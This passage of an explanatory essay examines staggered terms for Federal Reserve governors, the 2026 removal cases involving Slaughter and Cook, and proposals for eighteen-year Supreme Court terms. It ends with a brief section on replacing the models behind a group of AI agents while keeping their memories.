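Legislators give central bankers long staggered terms mainly to keep interest rates out of the control of politicians who are about to face an election. The overlapping terms also let central bankers, like members of other institutions, learn from colleagues who have been through a crisis.

### Easy money before an election

When a central bank cuts interest rates, people and companies borrow and spend more within months, but prices take longer to rise. A president who controlled the bank could cut rates before an election, take credit for the new jobs and deal with the inflation afterwards. According to Dziuda and Pflueger (2026), economists recognised this temptation after work by Kydland and Prescott in 1977 and by Barro and Gordon in 1983, and many countries responded by giving monetary policy to independent central banks.

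Inflation creates extra jobs only when it is unexpected. Suppose workers and firms expect inflation of 2 per cent and set wages accordingly, and the government then produces 5 per cent. Wages fall behind prices, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more people. Next time, workers expect 5 per cent and demand wages to match. The government gets 5 per cent inflation and no extra jobs, and a return to 2 per cent would make labour suddenly more expensive and put people out of work. The government would do better to promise 2 per cent and keep to it, but workers have little reason to believe such a promise shortly before an election.

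A central banker who doesn't need votes can make a promise of low inflation more credible, unless the president can install an ally whenever an election approaches. With long staggered terms, earlier presidents will have appointed most of the people who set interest rates. Those people also leave office at different times, so cooperation among them need not break down as it does in Cremer's model when everyone leaves together.

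### Why overlapping terms moderate policy

Parties may also disagree about how much inflation to accept. Suppose two parties are equally likely to win each election, and one wants inflation of 2 per cent and the other 6 per cent. If the winner sets policy, inflation changes after half of all elections. Now suppose a three-member board sets policy instead, with each election's winner filling one seat for a term of three elections. If the board adopts the median of the rates its members want, inflation changes after only one election in four. A change requires the two remaining members to disagree with each other and the newcomer to disagree with the departing member, and each of these has a probability of one half.

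The appointees in this example are all loyal partisans. Christopher Waller, an economist and now a Federal Reserve governor, studied policy boards in a 1989 article, *Monetary Policy Games and Central Bank Politics*. He later listed that article among models that left out the appointment process or treated it naively. *Appointing the Median Voter of a Policy Board* (Waller 1998) therefore added bargaining over each appointment.

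In his model, policy is a number between 0 and 1. Party 0 wants it at 0 and party 1 wants it at 1. The party that holds the presidency nominates a member, and the other party controls the Senate and can reject the nominee. The board has three seats with three-period terms, and one term ends each period. If the Senate rejects a nominee, the seat stays empty for that period and the remaining members decide. If the rejections continue, the board eventually has no members, and the winner of each election sets policy at its own extreme.

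Both parties compare each nominee with this shutdown. Suppose the two continuing members both want policy at level y. If the Senate accepts a nominee who also wants y, policy can stay at y for three periods even if the parties fill no more seats. If it rejects the nominee and the shutdown begins, the continuing members still keep policy at y for this period and the next. The two choices differ only in the third period, when policy is y if the Senate accepted the nominee and whatever the latest election winner wants if it didn't.

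If party 1 wins each election with probability p, the average policy under election winners is p. A nominee who wants exactly p is therefore as good as a shutdown for both parties, and neither can push the other into accepting anyone more extreme. If p is 0.6, the board settles at 0.6 and stays there. Without the board, policy would still average 0.6, but it would be at 1 after six elections in ten and at 0 after the other four.

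This perfect stability requires some unrealistic assumptions. The same party must never control both the presidency and the Senate, because it would then appoint pure partisans. Elections must be frequent compared with board terms, and each party's chance of winning must stay the same. The parties must also be indifferent to risk. A cautious Senate would accept a somewhat hostile nominee to avoid the risk of the next election, so appointees would lean towards the president's party, and policy would shift when the presidency changed hands. Waller found that dropping any one of these assumptions brings back some instability, but policy generally still varied less than without a board. Longer terms or more seats typically reduced the variation.

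Evidence from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, partly supports Waller's model. Falaschetti found that monetary policy was significantly looser when one party controlled both the presidency and the Senate than when control was split. Governors nominated and confirmed by the same party also preferred looser policy than other committee members. But Falaschetti's explanation is that both parties prefer loose money and can act on that preference more easily when nobody in the other party can object. This is closer to the temptation to cut rates before an election than to Waller's model, in which the two parties have opposite aims.

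In Sibert and Mihov's model, outsiders can't observe how strongly each central banker dislikes inflation. An independent committee with overlapping terms produces less inflation than a single policymaker who simply tries to minimise society's losses, but it can still respond to economic shocks, and is more likely to do so when they are larger. This addresses the concern that a committee insulated from politics might be too rigid in an emergency.

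### How long the terms should last

In *Central-Bank Independence, Economic Behavior, and Optimal Term Lengths*, Waller and Walsh (1996) show why terms should not be as long as possible, even if overlap moderates policy. Firms and workers often have to agree on wages before they know who will win an election. If one party aims for 2 per cent inflation and the other for 6, firms and workers might plan for 4, and either election result would then surprise them and disturb employment. A central banker whose term continues past the election reduces the surprise. But if society's preferences have shifted permanently, a longer term also keeps an outdated policy in place for longer.

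A simplified calculation shows the trade-off between frequent disruption and outdated policy. Suppose the disruption from each new appointment causes a loss of 10 points, society's preferences shift once every twenty years on average, and each year of outdated policy causes a loss of 4 points. A shift comes halfway through a term on average, so policy stays outdated for half a term. The average yearly loss is then 2.9 points with four-year terms, 2 with ten-year terms and 2.5 with twenty-year terms. The best length is ten years, but it would be only about five if preferences shifted four times as often.

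Waller and Walsh also found that the best term is longer for a "conservative" central banker, one who dislikes inflation more than most people do. A later reply, *Central-Bank Independence, Economic Behavior, and Optimal Term Lengths: Comment*, objects that a society chooses how conservative its central banker is, so it should choose this and the term length together.

Boards face the same trade-off. In *Long term appointment of central bankers*, Lindner (2000) models a board whose median member decides policy while the public's mood changes over time. In this model, longer terms make policy more moderate but also make the board more likely to lose touch with voters. March's organisation with a fixed membership had a similar problem, because it had no new members to notice when the facts changed.

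### The Federal Reserve's schedule and its record

On the Federal Reserve's schedule, a president fills only two of the board's seven seats in four years and does not appoint a majority until late in a second term. The chair must be a governor and serves a separate four-year term as chair, which requires its own Senate confirmation. A president can therefore expect to choose a chair well before appointing a majority, though the chair has only one vote.

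In practice, governors' time in office has differed greatly from the schedule. Leubsdorf (2025), in *Federal Reserve Board*, calculates that governors who have left since the board took its current form in 1936 served an average of 6.9 years, and half served less than 5.3. Many resigned before their terms ended, and others had joined only to finish a predecessor's term. Leubsdorf also lists the appointments, which can be compared with the number of terms due to end under each president.

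| President | Terms due to end | New governors appointed |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower (1953–61) | 4 | 4 |
| Carter (1977–81) | 2 | 6 |
| Reagan (1981–89) | 4 | 8 |
| George H. W. Bush (1989–93) | 2 | 3 |
| Clinton (1993–2001) | 4 | 6 |
| George W. Bush (2001–09) | 4 | 8 |
| Obama (2009–17) | 4 | 6 |
| Trump, first term (2017–21) | 2 | 4 |
| Biden (2021–25) | 2 | 4 |

Presidents from Eisenhower to Johnson appointed nine new Federal Reserve governors in 16 years, when Congress's schedule of staggered terms would have opened eight seats. Presidents from Nixon to Biden appointed 55 in 56 years, about twice the 28 that the schedule would have required.

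An early departure can also move a seat from one party's appointee to the other's. Randal Quarles, a Trump appointee, left in 2021, and Joe Biden appointed Michael Barr to the rest of his term, which runs until 2032. Other seats have stayed empty for years. In December 2020, Waller took a seat that Sarah Bloom Raskin had left in 2014. By Leubsdorf's dates, all seven seats were filled for only about 40 per cent of the time between August 1979 and August 2025, and at one point the board had only three governors.

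### Regional presidents and the European Central Bank

The seven governors share control of interest rates with the presidents of twelve regional Reserve Banks, five of whom vote at any one time. The presidents' five-year terms all end on the last day of February in years ending in 1 or 6. The regional banks' directors choose the presidents, but the Board of Governors must approve each appointment, so a majority of governors could refuse to renew all twelve at once. In December 2025 the board reappointed eleven, and the twelfth was retiring.

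The six members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve non-renewable eight-year terms. When the bank opened in 1998, governments gave the first members terms of between four and eight years so that the seats would not all open together. But anyone who replaces a member who leaves early starts a new eight-year term, and the end dates have since moved closer together. Three of the six members joined between June 2019 and January 2020, all with terms ending in 2027. The Federal Reserve's rule, under which a replacement serves only the rest of the predecessor's term, would have kept the dates apart.

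### What dismissal does to a staggered board

All these schedules assume that members can stay until their terms end. Waller's model explicitly assumes that a member who has joined the board cannot be removed. If a president can dismiss members at will, a fourteen-year term sets only the latest date on which a member must leave, and no carry-over is guaranteed.

The Senate's power to reject replacements gives a board limited protection if the president can dismiss its members. Suppose a president has three allies on a seven-member board. If he dismisses two of the other four, his allies can outvote the remaining two, even if the Senate never confirms another nominee. He may not need to dismiss anyone, because his power to do so gives members a reason to vote as he wants.

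Bebchuk and colleagues counted a staggered corporate board as effective only if shareholders could not dismiss directors without cause. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board have stronger protection, because the governments that appoint them cannot dismiss them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can do so, and only if the bank requests it and the member has committed serious misconduct or no longer meets the conditions for the job. American law lets the president dismiss a Federal Reserve governor "for cause" but does not define cause or specify who decides whether it exists.

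### Slaughter and the Federal Trade Commission

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided two cases on protection from removal, with opposite results. One concerned Rebecca Slaughter, whom Donald Trump had dismissed from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress created the FTC in 1914 with five commissioners. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and the law limits each party to three seats (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026).

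The Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the rule that a president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for cause. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had upheld the same protection in 1935, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive".

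The FTC's staggered terms are still in the statute, but they no longer prevent a new president from replacing the whole commission. The limit on each party's seats doesn't help much either, because the president can leave the other party's seats empty. The National Law Review notes that the decision left the agency, which was designed for five commissioners from both parties, with two, both from the president's party.

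### Cook and the Federal Reserve

The other case concerned Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038. On 25 August 2025 Trump announced that he was dismissing her. The head of the federal housing finance agency had accused her of claiming homes in both Michigan and Georgia as her main residence on mortgage applications in 2021, before she joined the board. Cook denies fraud. Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) reports that, according to her lawyers, she described the Georgia property as a vacation home.

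A district court ordered in September 2025 that Cook stay in office while she challenged her dismissal. An appeals court refused to suspend the order, as did the Supreme Court, by five votes to four. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) sets out the majority's reasons. Courts may review whether the president has a sufficient cause, and the governor must first receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, though the answer could be in writing.

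In the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the government argued that "cause" covered any concern the president might have about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. Cook wanted to limit it to grounds such as inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance. The majority rejected both definitions and required a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. A summary of the opinion identifies the central question as whether the governor is unfit for the job or the president just wants a more congenial replacement.

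The Court's ruling that Cook could stay in office during the case may matter as much as its definition of cause. The government had argued that even a governor who won should get a remedy, probably back pay, only after the litigation ended. A president could then have kept an opponent out of office for years on a weak charge. Slaughter had no such protection, because the Court had let Trump remove her while her case was under way.

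The majority also upheld the Federal Reserve's protection from removal. Roberts linked this protection to the governors' staggered terms. CPA Practice Advisor's *Supreme Court Rules Trump May Fire Heads of Independent Agencies* quotes him as writing that governors do not serve "at the President's pleasure" but have staggered fourteen-year terms and can be dismissed only for cause. He distinguished the Federal Reserve from other agencies by comparing it with the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had also shielded from political control.

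The Congressional Research Service describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far to the general rule in *Slaughter*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions and thought the Court should not have settled the constitutional question, which the government had not raised. Justice Clarence Thomas thought the law required only "a cause" and that the mortgage allegations were enough. Under his reading, governors' fourteen-year terms would give them little security.

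### The board at the end of 2026

The Court did not decide whether the allegations against Cook are true or would justify dismissal. It noted that Trump could try again if he gave her proper notice and a chance to respond. CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* reports that the White House wrote to her in August 2026 that Trump was considering dismissing her. On 7 October he set up a committee of three administration officials, including his economic adviser Kevin Hassett, to investigate and advise whether there is cause to dismiss her. Its closed hearing is scheduled for 14 December.

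Cook has refused to attend the White House hearing. In a letter released on 17 November, her lawyer called the committee "a façade" for a decision that Trump had already made. The committee has said it may hold her absence against her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). She remains a governor while the case continues, in one of the four seats that Trump did not fill.

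| Governor | Term ends on 31 January | President who appointed them to their current seat |
|---|---|---|
| Jerome Powell | 2028 | Obama |
| Christopher Waller | 2030 | Trump |
| Michael Barr | 2032 | Biden |
| Michelle Bowman | 2034 | Trump |
| Philip Jefferson | 2036 | Biden |
| Lisa Cook | 2038 | Biden |
| Kevin Warsh | 2040 | Trump |

The Senate confirmed Warsh on 13 May 2026, and he took office as chair on 22 May (Marianas Variety, *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed's Cook*). He replaced Powell, who has stayed on as a governor. Former chairs usually leave the board, and Powell's departure would have given Trump another seat to fill. Williams (2026), in *Who really controls the Fed board?*, warns that Powell's decision to stay, together with the lack of explicit rules on how the board governs itself, could lead to a power struggle of a kind not seen in a generation.

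Presidents can also pressure governors without dismissing them. While the Cook case was before the Supreme Court, the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Powell and subpoenaed the Federal Reserve. The department dropped the investigation in late April, which removed a major obstacle to Warsh's confirmation, according to WTTW News' *Supreme Court Says Fed's Cook Can Keep Her Job for Now* (2026).

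From January 2027 the Democrats will control the Senate and can reject Trump's nominees. Irwin (2026), in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, therefore thinks Trump's effort to fill the board with allies is over, and suggests that Powell, Barr and Jefferson may now feel freer to leave early. But the members who oppose Trump protect the board better by staying, even when the Senate can block his nominees. If one of the three left and the Senate confirmed nobody, Trump's appointees would hold three of six seats. If two left, they would have a majority of three to two.

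Powell can stay on the board longer than the table suggests, because a governor whose term has ended may continue until a successor takes the seat. If the Senate rejected every nominee for his seat in 2028, he could stay, whereas the seat would be empty if Trump dismissed him for cause before then. A president facing a hostile Senate therefore gains more from dismissing a governor than from waiting for the term to end.

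### How much control voters should have

The same protection that keeps a president from cutting rates before an election also keeps voters from quickly changing a policy they dislike. A governor who serves a full fourteen years stays through at least three presidential elections. Central banks' decisions also affect some people much more than others. The Cato Institute argues that after recent crises, central banks' huge purchases of government bonds made rich owners of financial assets richer, while poorer savers with bank deposits earned almost nothing. It adds that central banks appeared to suffer no consequences for their failures and even became more powerful. Decisions with such effects look less like technical matters and more like choices voters normally expect to control.

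Waller replies that voters still have some influence because they choose the president who nominates each new member, but they have to use it gradually. Elected politicians can also change the goals Congress gave the Federal Reserve, which are maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. They could also define the grounds for dismissal more precisely or abolish the protection from removal. *Institutions for Monetary Stability* proposes insulating policymakers further by having politicians choose a board of trustees, who would then choose the policymakers.

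Waller's reply works well for interest rates, where short-term political control can leave everyone with more inflation and no extra jobs. It works less well for decisions about who gains and who loses, because no similar argument shows that voters would be better off without control over them. Congress could reserve such decisions for elected officials and still leave interest rates to the board.

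The objection is also weaker because few governors stay for fourteen years. Recent presidents have usually appointed about four new governors in a four-year term, twice as many as the schedule provides. But this extra influence depends on when governors choose to resign, and they can wait for a president they like. If Congress wants voters to have more say, shorter terms that governors complete would be fairer than long ones that most leave early.

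## Eighteen-year terms for the United States Supreme Court

Federal Reserve governors usually leave long before their terms end, whereas Supreme Court justices have no fixed terms and have been staying longer. According to *Designing Supreme Court Term Limits* (Chilton, Epps and colleagues, 2021), justices who joined the Court between 1937 and 1950 served an average of 15.7 years. Those who joined between 1990 and 1994 served an average of about 26 years, even counting the two still on the Court in 2020 as having left that year.

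Under the best-known reform, each justice would serve a single eighteen-year term. One of the nine seats would open every two years, usually in an odd-numbered year, so every president would fill two seats in a four-year term. A two-term president would fill four, one short of a majority.

Supreme Court justices already leave one at a time, when they retire or die, so the Court, unlike the Senate, doesn't need staggered terms to keep its members from all leaving together. Reformers want staggered terms so that vacancies occur at regular intervals. Between 1937 and 2020, presidents appointed an average of 1.8 justices per four-year term, close to the two the reform would give them. But Franklin Roosevelt appointed five in his second term and Donald Trump three in his first, while four presidential terms passed without an appointment, including Jimmy Carter's only term. From 1969 to 2021, Republicans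 held the presidency for 32 of 52 years and made 15 of the 19 appointments.

Staggered eighteen-year terms would create a vacancy every 24 months, which is faster than in recent practice. If justices stay for 26 years, a court of nine has a vacancy about every 35 months. Since 1937, however, presidents have appointed a justice every 26 months on average, so staggered terms would be only slightly faster than that.

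Life tenure also lets justices influence who replaces them. In *Harvard's Maya Sen says high court should limit justice terms*, Sen contrasts Anthony Kennedy, whose retirement kept his seat in Republican hands, with Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who stayed through Barack Obama's presidency and died during Donald Trump's. Over the longer period, though, 59 per cent of retirements and 60 per cent of deaths occurred under a president from the justice's own side. Justices have little control over when they die, so the similar figures suggest that well-timed retirements gave neither party much of an advantage overall.

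### Forty years of proposals

Philip Oliver set out the basic plan in 1986 in a draft constitutional amendment with staggered eighteen-year terms. Interest grew in the mid-2000s, after the Court went from 1994 to 2005 without a vacancy. Steven Calabresi and James Lindgren published an influential version in 2006, and several rival plans appeared around the same time.

President Joe Biden set up a commission on the Court in 2021. The law professor Tom Ginsburg was one of its witnesses, and the Brennan Center's *Supreme Court Term Limits* cites his comparison with other countries' courts. The commission's final report took no position on whether to adopt the reform. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Case for Supreme Court Term Limits* (2023) later supported it, as did Biden in July 2024.

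No version is close to becoming law at the end of 2026. The Democrats' new Senate majority of 56 is too small to end a filibuster or reach the two-thirds vote that a constitutional amendment needs, and Trump can veto a statute until January 2029.

The five plans that Chilton and colleagues compared all end with nine justices on staggered eighteen-year terms. They differ in how they get there.

| Plan | Legal form | Justices already sitting | If a term-limited justice dies early | Average time until every justice has an eighteen-year term |
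|---|---|---|---|---|
| UVA Plan | amendment | leave in order of seniority | president appoints someone for the rest of the term | 11 to 13 years |
| Khanna bill (2020) | statute | keep life tenure; the Court grows for a time | a retired justice returns | about 35 years |
| Justices on Deck | statute | keep life tenure; new justices wait for a place | a retired justice returns | about 35 years |
| Renewal Act | statute | keep life tenure; regular appointments start after the last one leaves | president makes the next scheduled appointment early | about 45 years |
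| Northwestern Plan (Calabresi and Lindgren) | amendment | keep life tenure; successors take the next free slot in the schedule | president appoints someone for the rest of the term | about 52 years |

### Replaying the years since 1937

Chilton and colleagues used computer simulations to estimate who would have sat on the Court under each plan. They ran each plan for fifty years from every starting year between 1937 and 1970, inclusive. Control of the presidency and the Senate changed as it did in reality, and the justices already on the Court when a plan began left on their actual dates unless the plan removed them sooner.

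In the simulation, every new justice joined at age 55. For each year of service, a random draw determined whether a justice died, based on the death rates of federal judges of the same age and period. The plan's rules then determined the replacement. The simulation left out early resignations and counted every justice as a supporter of the appointing president's party.

Chilton and colleagues defined extreme imbalance as a Court on which one party's presidents had appointed at least three quarters of the justices (seven of nine). The real Court met that definition in 59.5 per cent of the years from 1937 to 2020. Under the five plans, the median share ranged from 27.5 per cent for the Khanna bill to 41.2 per cent for Justices on Deck. They summarise this as a reduction of almost half, though the reduction ranges from about 31 to 54 per cent depending on the plan.

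They attribute the improvement largely to the end of strategic retirement. Their own figures on retirements and deaths make that doubtful, as does the work they cite by Michael Bailey and Albert Yoon, who found that early retirements by liberals and conservatives roughly cancel out. The more likely reason is that scheduled vacancies prevent any president from having Roosevelt's luck.

The simulation also measured how often the majority passed from one party's appointees to the other's. In reality, this happened 0.9 times every twenty years. Four of the plans had lower medians, but this is weak evidence that term limits would make the Court more stable, because those plans take between 35 and 52 years to complete on average and each simulation lasted only fifty. For much of that time, their courts still included justices with life tenure. The UVA Plan, which is complete within sixteen years,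 is a better guide to how an established system would work. Under that plan, the majority changed 1.6 times every twenty years, nearly twice the real rate.

### Seven versions of Roe v. Wade

A new majority may overrule its predecessor's decisions. Sundby and Sherry tested this in *Term Limits and Turmoil* (2019) with *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that recognised a constitutional right to abortion. In their simulation, the longest-serving justice leaves every two years from 1975 to 2019. Each time, the new Court votes on whether to keep *Roe*, or to reinstate it if an earlier Court has overturned it.

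In Sundby and Sherry's simulation, every justice has a fixed probability of supporting *Roe*. In the middle version, a Democratic president's nominee has a 75 per cent probability if Democrats have an ordinary majority in the Senate, and 65 per cent if Republicans control it. A Republican president's nominee has a 25 per cent probability if Republicans have an ordinary majority, and 35 per cent if Democrats control the Senate. Sundby and Sherry simulated 10,000 votes for each Court and counted a reversal if most of them went against the existing precedent.

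Their seven models varied how loyal justices were to the president's party, how much influence the Senate had and how far justices deferred to precedent. With deference of 5 points, for example, each justice is 5 percentage points less likely to vote against the decision in force.

| Model | Loyalty | Deference to precedent | Other change | Reversals by 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moderate | none | none | 3 |
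| 2 | high | none | none | 3 |
| 3 | low | none | none | 3 |
| 4 | moderate | 5 points | none | 1 |
| 5 | moderate | 10 points | none | 1 |
| 6 | moderate | 5 points | stronger Senate | 1 |
| 7 | moderate | 5 points | no filibuster | 1 |

In the first model, the Court overturns *Roe* in 1987, restores it in 2009 and overturns it again in 2017. With more loyal justices, the swings are sharper, and the chance of overturning *Roe* rises from 14 to 62 per cent in two years. With less loyal justices, more than half of the 23 votes have close to even odds. Deference of 15 points removes every reversal.

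A small amount of deference can have such a large effect because the Court decides by majority. Suppose each justice has either a 75 or a 25 per cent probability of supporting *Roe*. A Court with five likely supporters and four likely opponents keeps *Roe* 58 per cent of the time. If an opponent replaces one supporter, the figure falls to 42 per cent, which the model counts as a reversal. If deference added 10 percentage points to each justice's probability of supporting *Roe*, the second Court would keep it 70 per cent of the time, and overturning it would become more likely than keeping it only with seven opponents. Once *Roe* was overturned, the same deference would protect the decision that replaced it.

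How much deference real justices show is therefore crucial. When the Court considered overturning *Roe* in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 1992, Republican presidents had appointed eight of the nine justices. Under the first model, *Roe* had only about a one in four chance of surviving. It survived by five votes to four, and all five votes came from Republican appointees. This suggests that the justices of that period were less partisan or more deferential than the model assumes, though one unlikely result does not refute the model.

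More recent decisions suggest less deference to precedent. The Court overturned *Roe* in 2022, and this year it overturned the 1935 precedent that protected members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal. Vanderbilt University's *Supreme Court term limits could lead to constitutional whiplash* (2019) reports that Sundby and Sherry doubted modern justices were deferential enough to prevent the swings. They also warn that, instead of a predicted reversal, the Court might make a series of exceptions that weaken a precedent without overturning it.

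### Why a balanced Court may reverse itself more often

The two studies seem to disagree because Chilton and colleagues mainly count who sits on the Court, while Sundby and Sherry estimate how it would treat one controversial decision. A seven-to-two majority can survive losing a justice, but a single appointment can change the result on a five-to-four Court, even though that Court is much more balanced. In the simulations of the five plans, 62 per cent of departures came when the Court was split five to four.

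The studies find similar rates of change, with 1.6 changes of majority every twenty years under the UVA Plan and about 1.4 reversals every twenty years in the models without deference. Together they suggest that an established system of eighteen-year terms would prevent long periods of one-party dominance but give the Court a new majority more often. Whether the law changed as often would depend on how much the justices respected precedent.

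Life tenure may not offer stability in the future either. In *The Supreme Court*, Cameron and Kastellec (2025) ran a thousand simulations of the Court up to 2100, assuming that life tenure continues and presidents keep choosing reliable ideological allies. They found almost no chance of a liberal median justice in the 2020s, and the Court still leaned conservative in the 2080s. In *The Future of the Supreme Court* (Kastellec and Cameron, 2024), they expected the median justice to swing regularly between two distant blocs as the present conservative majority faded. They projected that staggered term limits would prevent a lasting bias towards either side and make fights over appointments more frequent but less intense.

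These forecasts depend on election results that nobody can predict. The 2021 version gave the Democrats about a 70 per cent chance of keeping the White House in 2024, and the researchers had to update it after Trump won. Readers can change some of the assumptions in the online *MSC Simulator*, which starts with the Court as it was in January 2026, with six Republican and three Democratic appointees. One scenario phases in eighteen-year terms from 2026.

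Some critics doubt that eighteen-year terms would make fights over appointments less intense. Anthony Marcum, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Term Limits, 11 Justices, Balancing & More*, argues that regular vacancies would make the Court an issue in every campaign. He also worries that justices would use their position to prepare for their next job. One justice would always be in the last two years of a term, and in the simulations that justice belonged to a five-member majority in 42 per cent of cases.

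Chilton and colleagues think this danger is uncertain but still recommend limits on later employment. A former justice could probably find well-paid work whatever their voting record, but a government post would depend on staying popular with the party in power. Nearly every American state has term or age limits for its highest court, and Chilton and colleagues found little evidence that these limits distort judges' behaviour. A study of Italy's constitutional court, where judges serve nine years, found that judges put more effort into cases likely to help their reputations, but it did not show whether term limits were the cause.

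### Sitting justices and early deaths

The quickest way to start the schedule is to make the present justices leave in order of seniority. Calabresi and Lindgren rejected this as unfair to people who had accepted the job for life and to the presidents and senators who had appointed them. Chilton and colleagues reply that fairness to politicians should matter less than making the Court reflect elections. A party with a majority on the Court also has little reason to support removing its own appointees early, but if the plan won't take effect for decades, nobody has much reason to campaign for it.

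Keeping the present justices creates its own problems. Under the Khanna bill, new justices would join every two years while the old ones stayed, so the Court could in theory reach eighteen members. Justices on Deck would keep it at nine by making new appointees wait, which would use up part of their terms. Under the Renewal Act, appointees who arrived before the last life-tenured justice left could stay longer than eighteen years. Two appointees serving full eighteen-year terms would together serve 36 years, but those of the president in office when the Renewal Act began would together serve an average of 50.8 years.

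Once the schedule is running, a justice's early death still gives a president an extra seat to fill, even with seat-based terms, and the confirmation may come at a politically difficult time. Under the UVA Plan, 10.5 per cent of appointments fell in the last year of a presidential term when the other party controlled the Senate.

Bringing back a retired justice avoids that vote. The Court would need one more often if justices joined at an older age. In the simulations, a retired justice would be serving in 6 per cent of years if everyone joined at 50, and in 42 per cent if everyone joined at 60. Presidents could instead name substitutes when they make the original appointment, so that a death would never give a different president the seat.

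### Statute or amendment

Under the Constitution, federal judges hold office "during good Behaviour", which most lawyers read as life tenure. Most proposals are therefore constitutional amendments, which must pass both houses of Congress by a two-thirds vote and then be approved by three quarters of the states. The Renewal Act is meant to avoid the need for an amendment by leaving every justice in office for life. Only the nine most junior justices would normally hear cases, while their senior colleagues would do other judicial work.

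Whether Congress can impose eighteen-year terms by statute is an open constitutional question, and the justices would probably have to decide it themselves. Even if they upheld the statute, its schedule would take eighteen years to treat every president equally, and a later Congress could repeal it as soon as it became inconvenient.

An amendment would need to fix the number of seats as well as the length of terms. Congress can remove justices only by impeaching and convicting them, but it can add seats by ordinary law. A president with a friendly Congress could therefore gain a majority on the Court without waiting for anyone's term to end.

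### A Senate that refuses to confirm

Justice Antonin Scalia died in February 2016, and the Republican Senate refused to consider Merrick Garland, President Obama's nominee to replace him. The seat stayed empty for more than a year, until President Trump filled it. Eighteen-year terms would not prevent the Senate from leaving a seat empty in this way, and it would know years in advance which seats it could block.

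Suppose party A's appointees have a five-to-four majority on the Court. A president from party A serves four years and is succeeded by one from party B. Two terms end during each presidency, one held by an appointee of each party. If the Senate blocks both of the first president's nominees and confirms all of the second's, the second president fills four seats.

| | Both presidents fill two seats | Senate blocks the first president |
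|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5–4 for party A | 5–4 for party A |
| After the first president | 6–3 for party A | 4–3 for party A, two seats empty |
| After the second president | 5–4 for party A | 6–3 for party B |

Seat-based terms would do little to discourage the blockade. The two delayed appointees would leave on the original dates, but they could still serve about fourteen and sixteen years. Party A would also have a strong reason to retaliate when it next controlled the Senate.

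The Senate would often have the opportunity to block an opposing president's nominee. From 1937 to 2019, a president faced a Senate controlled by the other party in 16 of the 42 odd-numbered years. The 16 exclude 2001, when control changed in June. Ilya Shapiro, in the Cato Institute's *Term Limits Won't Fix Court*, warns that seats could be blocked in every period of divided government.

Shapiro also argued that the reform would hardly have changed the Court. He calculated in 2020 that if eighteen-year terms had already been in force, the Court would have had five Republican and four Democratic appointees. But for the end of 2026, the same method gives six Democratic appointees and three Republican ones, the reverse of the real Court in January, because Obama would have filled four seats, Biden two and Trump three.

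That count assumes every Senate would have confirmed the president's nominees. If Republicans had blocked Obama's 2015 choice and left the seat for Trump, the Democratic majority would be only five to four. The next seat, which Obama would have filled in 2009, would open in 2027. Trump would have to send his nominee to a Senate with 56 Democrats. If they refused to act, the Court would be tied at four to four until at least 2029.

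The Khanna bill would seat a nominee automatically if the Senate did nothing for 120 days. This would have helped Garland, but senators could defeat the rule by voting to reject every nominee. Calabresi proposed confining the president and senators together, with their pay frozen, until they agreed. Chilton and colleagues suggest less drastic remedies, such as seating a substitute the president chose in advance or taking nominations away from the next president of the party that blocked the seat.

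### Courts that already renew in parts

Other courts with partial renewal have ways to prevent one political body from leaving seats empty. France's Constitutional Council, which decides whether laws are constitutional, has nine appointed members with non-renewable nine-year terms, and three seats open every three years. The president of the republic and the presidents of the two houses of parliament each fill one. Parliamentary committees can reject a nominee only with three fifths of the votes cast.

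This makes blocking appointments much harder than in the United States, where a bare Senate majority is enough. France also divides the power to appoint, so a presidential election affects only some of the appointments. Even a French president who serves ten years will normally choose only three or four of the nine members.

Candidates for the International Court of Justice need a majority in both the United Nations General Assembly and the Security Council. In 2017 the two bodies disagreed over the last of five seats until Britain withdrew its candidate. If repeated votes fail, the court's statute allows a joint committee to propose a name. If that fails too, the judges already elected fill the seat from among the candidates who received votes. Judges can stand for re-election, which gives them a reason to avoid offending the governments that vote. American reformers propose a single term,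 which would remove that incentive.

Judges on the international court also stay until someone has filled their places, as Federal Reserve governors may. If the Supreme Court copied this rule, the Senate could no longer leave it short of justices by refusing to confirm nominees. But senators could use the same refusal to keep an outgoing justice who was an ally of the majority, so in those cases they would have more reason to block the president than they do now. The rule would work better with a deadline after which someone else made the appointment.

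## Replacing the models in a group of AI agents in stages

An operator who replaces the model behind an AI agent can keep the agent's memory, so the new model starts with a record of cases that another model handled. Human successors, such as new Supreme Court justices, cannot take over a predecessor's memory in this way. Keeping the memory makes it harder to say who has left the group and who has stayed.

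### What counts as a member

A "member" of an AI collective could refer to a role, such as reviewer or treasurer, which corresponds to a seat in a human institution. It could also refer to the agent that fills the role, along with its accumulated memory, or to the model version the agent runs on. When people join or leave a human institution, their memory and judgment come and go together, but the operator of an AI collective can replace either one and keep the other.

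Suppose a company has nine agents that review its software, each with its own role and memory. The table shows how much of the group stays the same after four changes.

| Change | Roles kept | Memories kept | Agents still on the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version for three agents | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| New version for all nine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| New version and empty memory for three | 100% | 67% | 67% |
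| Same version, but all memories erased | 100% | 0% | 100% |

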